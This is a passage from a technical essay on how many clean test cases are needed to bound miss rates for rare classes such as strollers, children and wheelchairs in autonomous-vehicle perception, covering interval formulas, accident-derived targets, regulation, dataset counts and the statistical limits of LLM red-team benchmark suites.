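Stopping rules are harder to set when a failure leads to a repair. In the reactor case, the regulator would not accept a program with a known fault, so the owner would have to fix any fault that the test revealed. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and give it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. Ignoring the program's earlier successes is cautious, but the proposal also ignores the evidence from an early failure that the program may be unreliable.

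Their alternative uses the whole test record and assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely. If the program fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then complete 5,635 demands without a failure, about 1,000 more than in the original test. If it fails on the first demand, it must complete 6,634. A failure on the last demand of the test requires only 2,033 more, which Littlewood and Wright consider too generous. They prefer to require a stated probability that the program will complete a given number of future demands without a failure. Under that requirement, every failure makes the next test longer than the original.

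Both rules assume that the repair does not make the program worse, and Littlewood and Wright admit that this is not cautious enough. The assumption is even harder to defend for a neural network, because retraining it on a missed stroller can change its response to every other image. A retrained detector therefore needs at least a full new test, and an early failure is a good reason to run a longer one.

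### Interval formulas for rare misses

All these plans use the exact bound. Many software packages and textbooks offer a simpler formula, based on the normal distribution, for a two-sided 95% interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed fraction of misses. When the test finds no misses, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the detector never misses. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the test results, has the same fault because those results contain no misses to draw.

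*Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, by Looney and McCracken, discusses a study of whether dental equipment disturbs implanted nerve stimulators. The study had no failures in 70 trials, and the researcher wanted a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate. The normal formula gave a limit of zero. Eight other formulas gave limits between 3.2% and 5.8%, and Looney and McCracken recommend the exact formula, which gave 4.2%.

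The normal formula can be unreliable even when a test finds a few misses. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, which is the share of repeated test runs in which the interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 test cases and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper limit after one miss, about 2.96/n, falls just below 0.5% at 592 cases, so the interval then lies entirely below the true rate after one miss as well as after none. Brown and colleagues object to the common textbook rule that permits the formula when at least five or ten misses are expected, because nobody can check this without knowing the true rate and because coverage can still fall to about 87.5% when five are expected.

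For a test set of a given size, the formula performs worse when misses are rarer. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, found that with a true rate of 0.1% and about 600 test cases, its intervals contained the true rate 45.2% of the time. More than half of test sets like this contain no misses, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. With about 24,000 test cases, or 24 expected misses, coverage was 93.1%, and the better formulas did about equally well. The choice of formula therefore matters most when misses are few, as they usually are for a rare slice.

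Evaluators of language models have the same problem, because some of their tests contain only 15 or 20 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated the results of 80,000 tests, of three to 100 questions each, for models of known accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This figure overstates the coverage for safety tests, because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the intervals at 100 questions contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

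Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which also uses the normal distribution but calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The other is a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is also Bayesian but gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Both teams consider the exact interval too wide for ordinary use, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* notes that practitioners still use it widely.

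These recommendations rest largely on average performance over many true rates. A safety test has a narrower purpose, which is to stop a detector that exceeds one particular rate. The next table shows how many clean tests each formula would require for a one-sided 95% bound of 0.1%, and how often a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass:

| Formula | Bound after n clean tests | Clean tests required | Chance that a detector at 0.1% passes |
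|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | about 1.9/n | 1,920 | 15% |
| Mid-p | about 2.3/n | 2,302 | 10% |
| Wilson | about 2.7/n | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | about 3/n | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Exact | about 3/n | 2,995 | 5.0% |

The Wilson formula needs 292 fewer tests, but its error rate rises to 6.7%. With the unmodified Jeffreys formula, the error rate rises to 15%. Brown and colleagues noticed this weakness near zero and proposed a modified version that gives the same limit as the exact formula when there are no failures.

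The mid-p formula is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defend it with a new criterion. Coverage may fall below the stated level at some true rates if it averages at least that level over each narrow range between two neighbouring limits. They argue that intervals that don't meet the usual definition of confidence should at least meet a clear substitute. But a detector has one true miss rate, and coverage at that rate may be too low even when the average over nearby rates is good.

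Garthwaite and colleagues also show that the exact method can be too cautious. In samples of 20, its 97.5% upper limits often have a true coverage above 98.5%. This happens because the number of misses must be a whole number, so the error rate usually cannot exactly match the permitted one. A team can avoid nearly all of this excess by choosing the number of tests to suit its target. With 2,995 tests and no misses allowed, a detector that misses exactly 0.1% of cases passes 4.996% of the time, just under the 5% limit, which a shorter test would exceed.

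## Test sizes worked back from accident statistics and hazard limits

The test plans so far have assumed a target rate, usually 0.1%. In a real project, the target has to follow from how much harm the vehicle may cause, which regulators and engineers usually state per hour or per kilometre of driving. A set of test strollers has no driving time or distance, so the team has to convert the limit into a miss rate per encounter.

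### From harm per hour to misses per encounter

A detector's misses harm someone in a stroller only if three things happen together: the car meets a stroller, the detector misses it, and the miss leads to an injury. The rate of harm is therefore a product:

harm per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate × chance that a miss causes harm

Rearranging it gives the target:

target miss rate = allowed harm per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that a miss causes harm)

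Suppose the limit is one harmful event in ten million hours and the car meets one stroller per 100 hours. If every miss causes harm, the detector can miss at most one stroller in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 encounters with no misses. If only one miss in 100 causes harm, perhaps because most strollers are not in the car's path, the detector can miss up to one in 1,000, and about 3,000 encounters with no misses are enough.

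This example lets strollers use up the whole limit. If they may cause only 1% of the permitted harm, every test has to be 100 times as long:

| Harm allowed from missed strollers | Misses that cause harm | Allowed miss rate | Clean encounters | Ordinary driving needed to meet them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | all | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 hours |
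| 1 in 1 billion hours | all | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 billion hours |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million hours |

The driving time in the last column does not depend on how rare strollers are. If the car met them ten times less often, the allowed miss rate would be ten times higher and the test would need a tenth as many encounters, but each encounter would take ten times as long to find. Rarity reduces the work of testing only if the team can seek out strollers or stage encounters with them.

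The chance that a miss causes harm matters as much as the miss rate, and it also needs evidence. As Kläs and colleagues note, other parts of the vehicle often stop a component's failure from becoming a hazard. But to show directly that at most one miss in a hundred causes harm, a team would need 299 harmless misses in a row. A detector that misses one stroller in 1,000 produces 299 misses in about 300,000 encounters, so the direct proof would take as many encounters as the assumption saved. Teams therefore estimate this chance from simulations and accident statistics.

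It also has to be the chance of harm after an actual miss, which can differ from the average over all encounters. Suppose a tenth of strollers appear at night, all the misses happen then, and a miss would cause harm 10% of the time at night and never by day. The average over all encounters is 1%, but the chance of harm after an actual miss is 10%, so a team that used the average would allow ten times too many misses.

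*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the failure limits in the international industrial standard IEC 61508. At the strictest of its four levels, a part that acts only occasionally may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show. A part in constant use may fail at most once in 100 million hours. The standard treats anything needed more than once a year much like constant use, so the hourly limit applies to a car that meets a stroller every 100 hours, which will usually happen several times a year. If every miss is harmful, that limit allows one miss in a million strollers, which takes about three million encounters without a miss to show.

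### Who sets the limit

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking accident data into account, and suggests a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation only in a footnote. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains that this figure comes from current EU accident data for all drivers. It therefore doesn't reflect what a careful driver or the best available technology could achieve, which the regulation also tells manufacturers to consider. The guidance suggests tightening the criteria over time.

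The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft of this rule because it let manufacturers, rather than the authorities, decide how safe their vehicles had to be. The objection has some merit, because a tenfold change in the limit changes the size of every test tenfold.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the footnote unchanged. It made it possible to sell unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, and added tests for them with the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. Testers place it in up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. These tests can expose a bad system, but they provide little information about its miss rate. Even if the eight positions were a random sample,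 eight successes would give an upper bound of 31% on that rate.

Regulators outside the EU have also avoided relying on a single number. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. It centres on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, monitor their vehicles in use and show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk". A test size can be calculated from that requirement only after someone sets a numerical limit for unreasonable risk.

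*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW worked back from accident statistics to test sizes for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams. In the paper's illustrative numbers, human driving causes 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and the system must stay below that rate by a safety margin. The engineers then list hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk.

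In one scenario, the car in front swerves around a vehicle that is standing partly in the lane. This happens once every 50 hours. If the system does nothing, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. If one death per billion hours is allowed, the system may fail at most once in two million cases. Werling and colleagues say that about two million trials without a failure would be needed, but this only brings their average estimate of the failure rate down to the target. Bringing the 95% upper bound down to the target takes about six million. They consider even two million impossible to collect, so they use three kinds of sensor, each of which needs far less test evidence.

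### Equal shares or equal protection

Dividing a total in this way allows a class that the car meets less often to have a higher miss rate without exceeding its share of the harm, but each member of that class then bears more risk per encounter.

Suppose the car meets 100 other pedestrians an hour, so strollers are again about one in 10,000, and the allowance for each group is one death in ten million hours. If one miss in a hundred is fatal, the detector can miss one stroller in 1,000 and stay within this allowance, but only one other pedestrian in ten million. A child whose stroller passes ten such cars a day would have a 3.6% chance of being killed within a year, compared with about one in 270,000 for another pedestrian who passes as many cars. If the car met a class less than once in 100,000 hours, the detector could miss every one and still stay within the same allowance.

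Werling and colleagues judge a system by its total risk, so engineers can move risk allowances between scenarios during development and leave some rare hazards without any protection. In their example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. They assume the system never reacts, and accept this because it adds less than 1% to the permitted risk. This approach directs effort to where it prevents the most injuries. It also fits the principle of a positive risk balance, which compares the average harm from automated and human driving. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, quote the German government's ethics commission in favour of that principle, although the commission also says automation should improve safety for "all road users".

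Wiesbrock takes the opposite position in the report on obstacle detection for trains, requiring the limit on missed people to hold for each group separately. Some established criteria also protect individuals. Kläs and colleagues mention Minimum Endogenous Mortality, which compares the risk a technology adds for one person with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Goldman and Tsotsos give a British upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death for each worker in a large industrial plant. The child in the example would face 36 times that risk.

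The JRC's guidance has elements of both positions. It combines the remaining risks of all scenarios into one figure to compare with the threshold, but warns that simply adding them up "can lead to wrong conclusions and is not suitable". Under the guidance, approval authorities should also look for scenarios with a high remaining risk and ask for extra measures there, but it does not set a limit per person.

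Considering who is exposed to each risk resolves much of the disagreement. Any driver might meet a falling tree, glare or heavy rain, so those risks are spread thinly over everyone, and a share of the total is a reasonable limit. A wheelchair user, by contrast, is in the rare slice at every encounter. An allowance that looks tiny per hour of driving falls repeatedly on the same few people, so slices made up of particular people need a limit per person as well.

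Proving such a limit can take a very large test. In the example, showing that the miss rate for strollers is as low as for other pedestrians would take 30 million stroller encounters without a miss, instead of 3,000. The British upper limit could serve as a minimum standard. For a child who passes ten cars a day, it allows about one miss in 36,500 encounters, which takes about 109,000 encounters without a miss to prove. That limit was set for adults who chose their jobs and is hardly strict enough for a child in a stroller, so the right number of test encounters is probably higher.

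### A German estimate in frames

Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how many labelled camera frames it would take to prove directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They started from the 3,046 road deaths in Germany in 2019, or four per billion kilometres, and multiplied by one factor after another:

| Factor | Best case | Frames so far | Worst case | Frames so far | Basis |
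|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | – | 2.5 billion km | – | Statistics; the tenfold increase is assumed |
| Distance per labelled frame | 10 m | 25 billion | 1 m | 2.5 trillion | Assumed |
| Statistical confidence | × 3 (95%) | 75 billion | × 9.2 (99.99%) | 23 trillion | Calculated |
| Improvement on human drivers | × 10 | 750 billion | × 100 | 2,300 trillion | Assumed |
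| Perception's share of the permitted risk | 1/2 | 1.5 trillion | 1/10 | 23,000 trillion | Assumed |

The best case therefore requires 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of the country's economic output that year. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct proof without further assumptions is largely infeasible.

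Gottschalk and colleagues are open about which factors are assumptions. The worst-case test size is about 15,000 times the best-case one, and the choice of confidence level accounts for only a factor of three. Most of the rest comes from guesses about how much safer than people a machine should be, how far a car must drive before a new frame counts as new evidence, and how much of the risk to allot to perception. The first is a political question, and they ask for public debate on it.

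Two further choices raise the estimate. The first is to treat every perception failure as fatal. If only one failure in a hundred were fatal, 15 billion frames would be enough. Counting injuries instead of deaths would also cut the number by a factor of about a hundred, since injuries are that much more common. The second choice is to include all frames, even those of empty road. Gottschalk and colleagues considered leaving these out but decided against it, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that looked harmless to people. This is a good reason to include them when the claim is about the whole perception system. Testing a claim about missed strollers requires only encounters with strollers, but that test doesn't cover braking for objects that aren't there.

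### The case against proof by testing alone

Before self-driving cars, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that some reliability targets for aircraft computers are too strict to test. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

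Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion should give it an even chance of running for as long again. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without a failure to expect an even chance of another billion. A favourable earlier opinion helps only if it already contains most of the conclusion. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

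Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first and later repairs improve reliability less. In test data from a military command system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A developer's good record also adds little confidence. After ten successful projects out of ten, the same kind of observer should still give the next one an 8% chance of missing its target.

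Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, replied that the software itself need not be so reliable. If testing can show at best one failure in 10,000 hours, then 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes, partly because pilots and backup systems keep most failures from causing accidents. Bishop thinks this can reduce the risk by a factor of about 1,000, to one accident in ten million hours, which is still 100 times the aviation target rate.

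The rest of Bishop's argument relies on repairs. Suppose that one dangerous fault remains, that each failure has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a successful repair, and that one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If the fleet is grounded during each attempted repair, it will have an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents before the fault is fixed, regardless of the fault's failure rate. If the fleet keeps flying and repairs take three months, the average rises to 0.021 accidents, or about 1.3 per billion hours over five years of sales, which is close to the target.

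The argument doesn't apply well to a stroller detector. The detector's misses don't come from one fault that engineers can remove, and retraining may create new ones. If the car doesn't hit a stroller the detector missed, there may be nothing to investigate. Bishop also concedes that early users could face a higher risk than the lifetime average, and that regulators did not accept such arguments.

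In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their main point but noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is right. They also rejected two uses of their work. Some engineers had cited it to defend certification without any numerical evidence, and others had credited them with a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini writes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".

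Goldman and Tsotsos go further and argue that larger image sets will not help, because people collect images from convenient places and so never get a random sample. They would rather examine how a model reaches its decisions. But they allow an exception where a natural process supplies the cases, such as all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year. A fleet that recorded every stroller it met would have a similar sample, valid for where and when it drove.

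Butler and Finelli's own exception matters more for rare slices. Testing cannot confirm that a flight computer meets their targets because it handles at least ten inputs a second, so it may fail on only about three inputs in a quadrillion. A system that receives one input a month could have a far higher failure rate per input and still meet the same target. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing it would take 16 days. They thought this had little practical use, since slow systems usually take longer to test and somebody has to check the answers. A stroller detector is closer to the exception than a flight computer is. A computer could run 300,000 recorded encounters in about eight hours at a tenth of a second each, but a car that met one stroller per 100 hours would need 30 million hours to record them.

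## What existing test sets can support for rare classes

Running a detector on recorded strollers is quick, but somebody has to record and label them first. Public driving datasets are the obvious source. One of the best known, nuScenes, has 1.4 million labelled boxes around objects, drawn from 1,000 20-second scenes in Boston and Singapore. Very few of those boxes contain strollers, and many of the ones that do show the same stroller.

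### Children, strollers and wheelchairs in nuScenes

Researchers usually train a detector on one part of nuScenes and report results on another, the validation split. This has 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled frames, with roughly 122,000 boxes close enough to count, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). The number of separate objects is much lower, since annotators labelled each object twice a second for as long as it stayed in view. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, counted the distinct objects in each class. The table combines their counts with the box totals from *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset. The last column gives the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate if a detector found every object in the validation split:

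| Class | Boxes, training and validation | Distinct objects, training and validation | Distinct objects, validation only | Best possible bound, validation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 10,690 | 1,820 | 0.16% |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 542 | 85 | 3.5% |
| Child | 2,066 | 141 | 19 | 15% |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 63 | 8 | 31% |
| Personal mobility (scooters, skateboards) | 395 | 24 | 4 | 53% |
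| Police officer | 727 | 34 | 3 | 63% |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 18 | 0 | none |

A detector that finds all eight strollers could still miss almost one in three on the road. The validation split provides no evidence about wheelchairs. Even the 1,820 adults are too few to show a miss rate below 0.1%.

A company that has never trained on nuScenes could test its detector on both splits. If the detector missed no objects, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.1% for children, 4.6% for strollers, 8.4% for police officers and 15% for wheelchairs. These bounds count each object once, because boxes of the same object are not independent tests. Treating the 503 boxes of the 18 wheelchairs as independent would wrongly lower the wheelchair bound to 0.6%.

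More data of the same kind would add rare cases slowly. The training and validation scenes last about 4.7 hours. At the rate strollers appear in them, collecting 2,995 strollers would take about 225 hours of labelled footage, and collecting 2,995 wheelchairs would take nearly 800. Ordinary driving would probably take longer, because the nuScenes team chose its routes partly to capture rare classes.

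Liu and colleagues wanted to train detectors on rare classes from a few examples, but found the official validation split too small to give convincing results. They kept ten objects per class for training and moved some of the others into the validation split. This leaves at most 53 strollers for testing, which would lower the best possible bound from 31% to 5.5%. But more than half of the strollers in the official split were less than 40% visible, so the researchers favoured clearly visible ones when choosing which to move. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but it is a problem for a safety claim because the enlarged test set contains a higher share of easy strollers than the original recordings.

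They also dropped wheelchairs, because 18 were too few to split between training and testing. Dropping the rarest classes is common.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

The standard nuScenes benchmark doesn't report results for any of these rare classes. A table in the supplement to the dataset's paper, *nuScenes* (2020), shows that the benchmark merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults into one pedestrian class, and does not score strollers, wheelchairs or personal mobility devices. The validation split has 1,927 pedestrians under this definition, including 19 children, so a detector that missed every child and nobody else would have a pedestrian miss rate of 1.0%.

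An overall score can also hide failures on rare classes in datasets made for other purposes. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) presents images of street obstacles for a system that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians. People and cars make up 36.2% of the labelled objects in its test split, and the paper notes that a model could find a high share of all objects while missing every fire hydrant. It therefore reports the share of objects found in each class.

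In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) proposed scoring 18 nuScenes classes separately, including children and strollers but not wheelchairs. They found that the largest class has 1,670 times as many labels as the smallest in nuScenes, and 2,500 times as many in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. The ratios are only 500 in iNaturalist and 1,000 in ImageNet-LT, two image collections that researchers use to study rare classes. Since the bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about 3/n, a class with 1,670 times fewer independent cases has a bound about 1,670 times higher.

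*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) continued this work, and a 2026 version includes results for recent detectors. The measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The best system combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It scores 89.2 for adults, 45.4 for strollers, 32.1 for children and 16.1 for police officers. An earlier lidar detector, retrained on all the classes without other changes, scored 0.1 for children and 0.1 for strollers.

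These scores are much less exact than they look. The best system gains 4.6 points on strollers over the next best version, but with only eight strollers in the split, one or two of them could account for the whole difference. Ma and colleagues also tuned settings for each class to maximise its validation score, apparently on the same set they report results on. With so few objects, that can easily raise a score without improving the detector. The jump from 0.1 to 45.4 is much harder to explain by luck.

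A detector can also score low on a rare class even when it locates the objects. Ma and colleagues found that lidar detectors locate most objects but often misclassify rare ones, for example by labelling a child as an adult. A car might still brake correctly after that mistake, so a team has to decide whether a wrong label counts as a miss before using any of these datasets for a safety claim.

### Argoverse 2 and newer datasets

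Argoverse 2 labels 26 classes, and strollers and wheelchairs are among those it scores. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that CenterPoint, a lidar detector, has an average precision of 67.6 for ordinary vehicles and 0.5 each for strollers and wheelchairs. Scoring these classes is an improvement, but the validation split has only 150 recorded sequences. If each sequence contained a different stroller and the detector found them all, the bound on its failure rate would be 2.0%. A bound of 0.1% would require about 20 different strollers in each sequence.

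Newer datasets have similar gaps. *DrivIng* (2026) has 12 classes and recordings made by day, at dusk and at night. One of its two rarest classes, OtherPedestrian, has no labels in the night sequence, so the dataset cannot be used to bound the failure rate for that class at night. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) combines recordings from several vehicles and from sensors at intersections. Its benchmark excludes animals and a class called Other because the dataset has too few examples of them.

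Some slices can't be measured because nobody labelled them. A dataset may contain many children, but if they are all labelled "pedestrian", an evaluator can't calculate the miss rate for children. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, reports that traditional datasets lack age labels and often contain too few young people across different conditions. Labelling existing images by age is slow, but it is cheaper than driving until enough new children appear.

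Another option is to build a dataset around the rare class. *PMMA* (2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, does this for pedestrians who use mobility aids and tests seven detectors on the data. The paper notes that datasets recorded from vehicles are limited by what the car can see and by short sequences. However, the car's view is what matters for a claim about a car. A purpose-made dataset can supply many more wheelchair users than nuScenes, but the results will carry over to the road only if conditions there are similar to those in the dataset.

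### Test suites for language models

Language models have a similar shortage of test cases. Developers test them with red-team suites, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A category of harm corresponds to a slice, and a harmful answer corresponds to a miss. In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used suites and calculated what their sizes allow them to show. The calculation treats each prompt as an independent test. The table gives the results for three of the suites:

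| Suite | Prompts | 95% bound if no answer is harmful | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 78% | 97.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | almost zero | 12% | 81% |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none across all 520 AdvBench prompts. A developer who sees a clean result therefore learns little about whether the rate is 0.1% or much lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, which is more than even the largest suite contains.

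The suites do much better when the true failure rate is 1%. A suite then needs only 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. Kaur cites this result against critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless. A run with no failures can support a claim about common harms, and a developer can calculate before testing whether the suite is large enough for that claim.

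The 2,100 prompts in the SafetyBench subset, however, are multiple-choice questions that test safety knowledge, with 300 in each of seven categories. A perfect score in one category bounds the rate of wrong answers in that category at about 1%. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Kaur acknowledges both differences and compares the suites only because developers use all of them to support claims that a model is safe to release.

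The prompts may also differ from those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench suites with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. An attacker's prompts may look more like AdvBench than like ordinary conversation, which weakens this evidence against the suites.

Published safety reports often omit the numbers needed for such a calculation. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. That result was in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal, so the two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts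 had a problem, so the share of bad responses is unknown. A perception team would have the same difficulty if it knew how many strollers its detector had missed at least once, but not how many frames it had missed them in.

### Why it is easier to prove a slice bad

A few hundred cases can show that a detector is bad on a slice, but not that it is very good. If it misses 30 of 300 strollers, the lower 95% confidence bound on its miss rate is 7.3%, meaning that a detector with a true miss rate of 7.3% would miss 30 or more only 5% of the time. That is enough to reject a claim that the miss rate is 1% or 0.1%. If it misses none of the 300, the upper bound is 0.99%, which is too high to confirm a claim of 0.1%.

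A small test set can more easily show that a detector exceeds a safety target than that it meets one, because safety targets are close to zero. The binomial calculation is the same for misses and detections, so 300 misses in 300 tests would show a miss rate above 99%, just as 300 detections would show one below 1%. For a target of 0.1%, a test of 300 strollers should produce 0.3 misses on average, so two misses are enough to show at 95% confidence that the detector exceeds the target. Zero misses is the best possible result, but it would happen 74% of the time at exactly the target rate, so it is only weak evidence that the detector meets the target.

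A single miss in a test of 51 strollers is enough to show that a detector's miss rate is above 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 strollers without a miss, almost 60 times as many. A small test can therefore catch bad detectors early. A detector that misses 5% of strollers will miss at least one of 30 about 79% of the time, which is enough to reject the 0.1% target. If the detector finds all 30, the team learns only that its miss rate is probably not very high.

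When one miss can decide the result, the team has to check that the miss is real, because an annotator may have labeled a shopping trolley as a stroller. The team must also have chosen the slice before seeing the results.

Kaur describes the difference by how far a result should change an evaluator's mind about which of two possible harm rates is correct, when one is twice the other. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.03, while one harmful answer shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.9. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 14. Kaur says that the clean run outweighs a single failure in this case, which is a little misleading because only one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate. The expected number of harmful answers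 is about five at the higher rate and three at the lower.

Even six cases can reveal a serious weakness. *Passable for Whom?* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge whether pavements are accessible, tested a detector on images that included six places where a curb ramp was missing, and the detector identified two of them. Four failures in six are consistent with a failure rate between 27% and 94%. The study describes this as a potentially important gap that needs confirmation with more examples. Those examples would mainly show how large the problem is, since a low failure rate is already very unlikely if the six places are typical.

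### Children and adults

*Bias Behind the Wheel* provides the clearest example of this kind of evidence. Its four datasets had 19,524 adults and only 591 children, and its eight detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children on average, a gap of 20 percentage points. The typical sampling error is about two percentage points for children and 0.3 for adults, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

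The gap also appeared in much smaller samples. Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset and detector, although no dataset had more than 233 children and the one recorded at night had 68. Two detectors tied for the lowest miss rate on children at night, 33.8%, which corresponds to 24 of 71 children across the datasets. That puts their true miss rate above 24%.

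The same images could not show that a detector is safe for children. If a future detector found all 591 children, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.51%, about five times a target of 0.1%. For the 71 children at night, the bound would be 4.1%.

These miss rates come from research models working on single images, so they do not describe cars on the road, whose cameras capture the same child many times as the car approaches. But the researchers included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so the test left out many of the hardest cases. The researchers suggest that children's smaller size in the image may explain the gap. That explanation would help engineers fix the gap, but a child whom the detector misses because of size is in just as much danger.

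An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found a similar pattern with far fewer children. Brandão labelled 589 pedestrians, about 41 (7%) of them children, in a standard set of street photographs. Of 33 detection methods, 27 had a higher miss rate for children than for adults, including all of the best 24. Averaged over all 33, the miss rate for children was about 1.3 times the rate for adults. But every method was tested on the same children, so if those children happened to be in awkward poses or far from the camera, all 33 methods would do badly on them. Testing more methods cannot correct for that, which makes the later study, with 591 children in four datasets, much better evidence.

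Recent work has looked more at posture and occlusion than at age. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12. For the best one, Cascade R-CNN, miss rates differed by less than one percentage point between groups at the lowest confidence cutoff, except when something hid the lower body. Detecting gaps this small requires far larger samples. If a detector missed 5% of adults and 6% of children, a study would need about 3,100 children for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, even with unlimited adults. With 591 children, it could reliably detect only gaps of about two and a half points or more.

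## A published safety case and the problem of repeated frames

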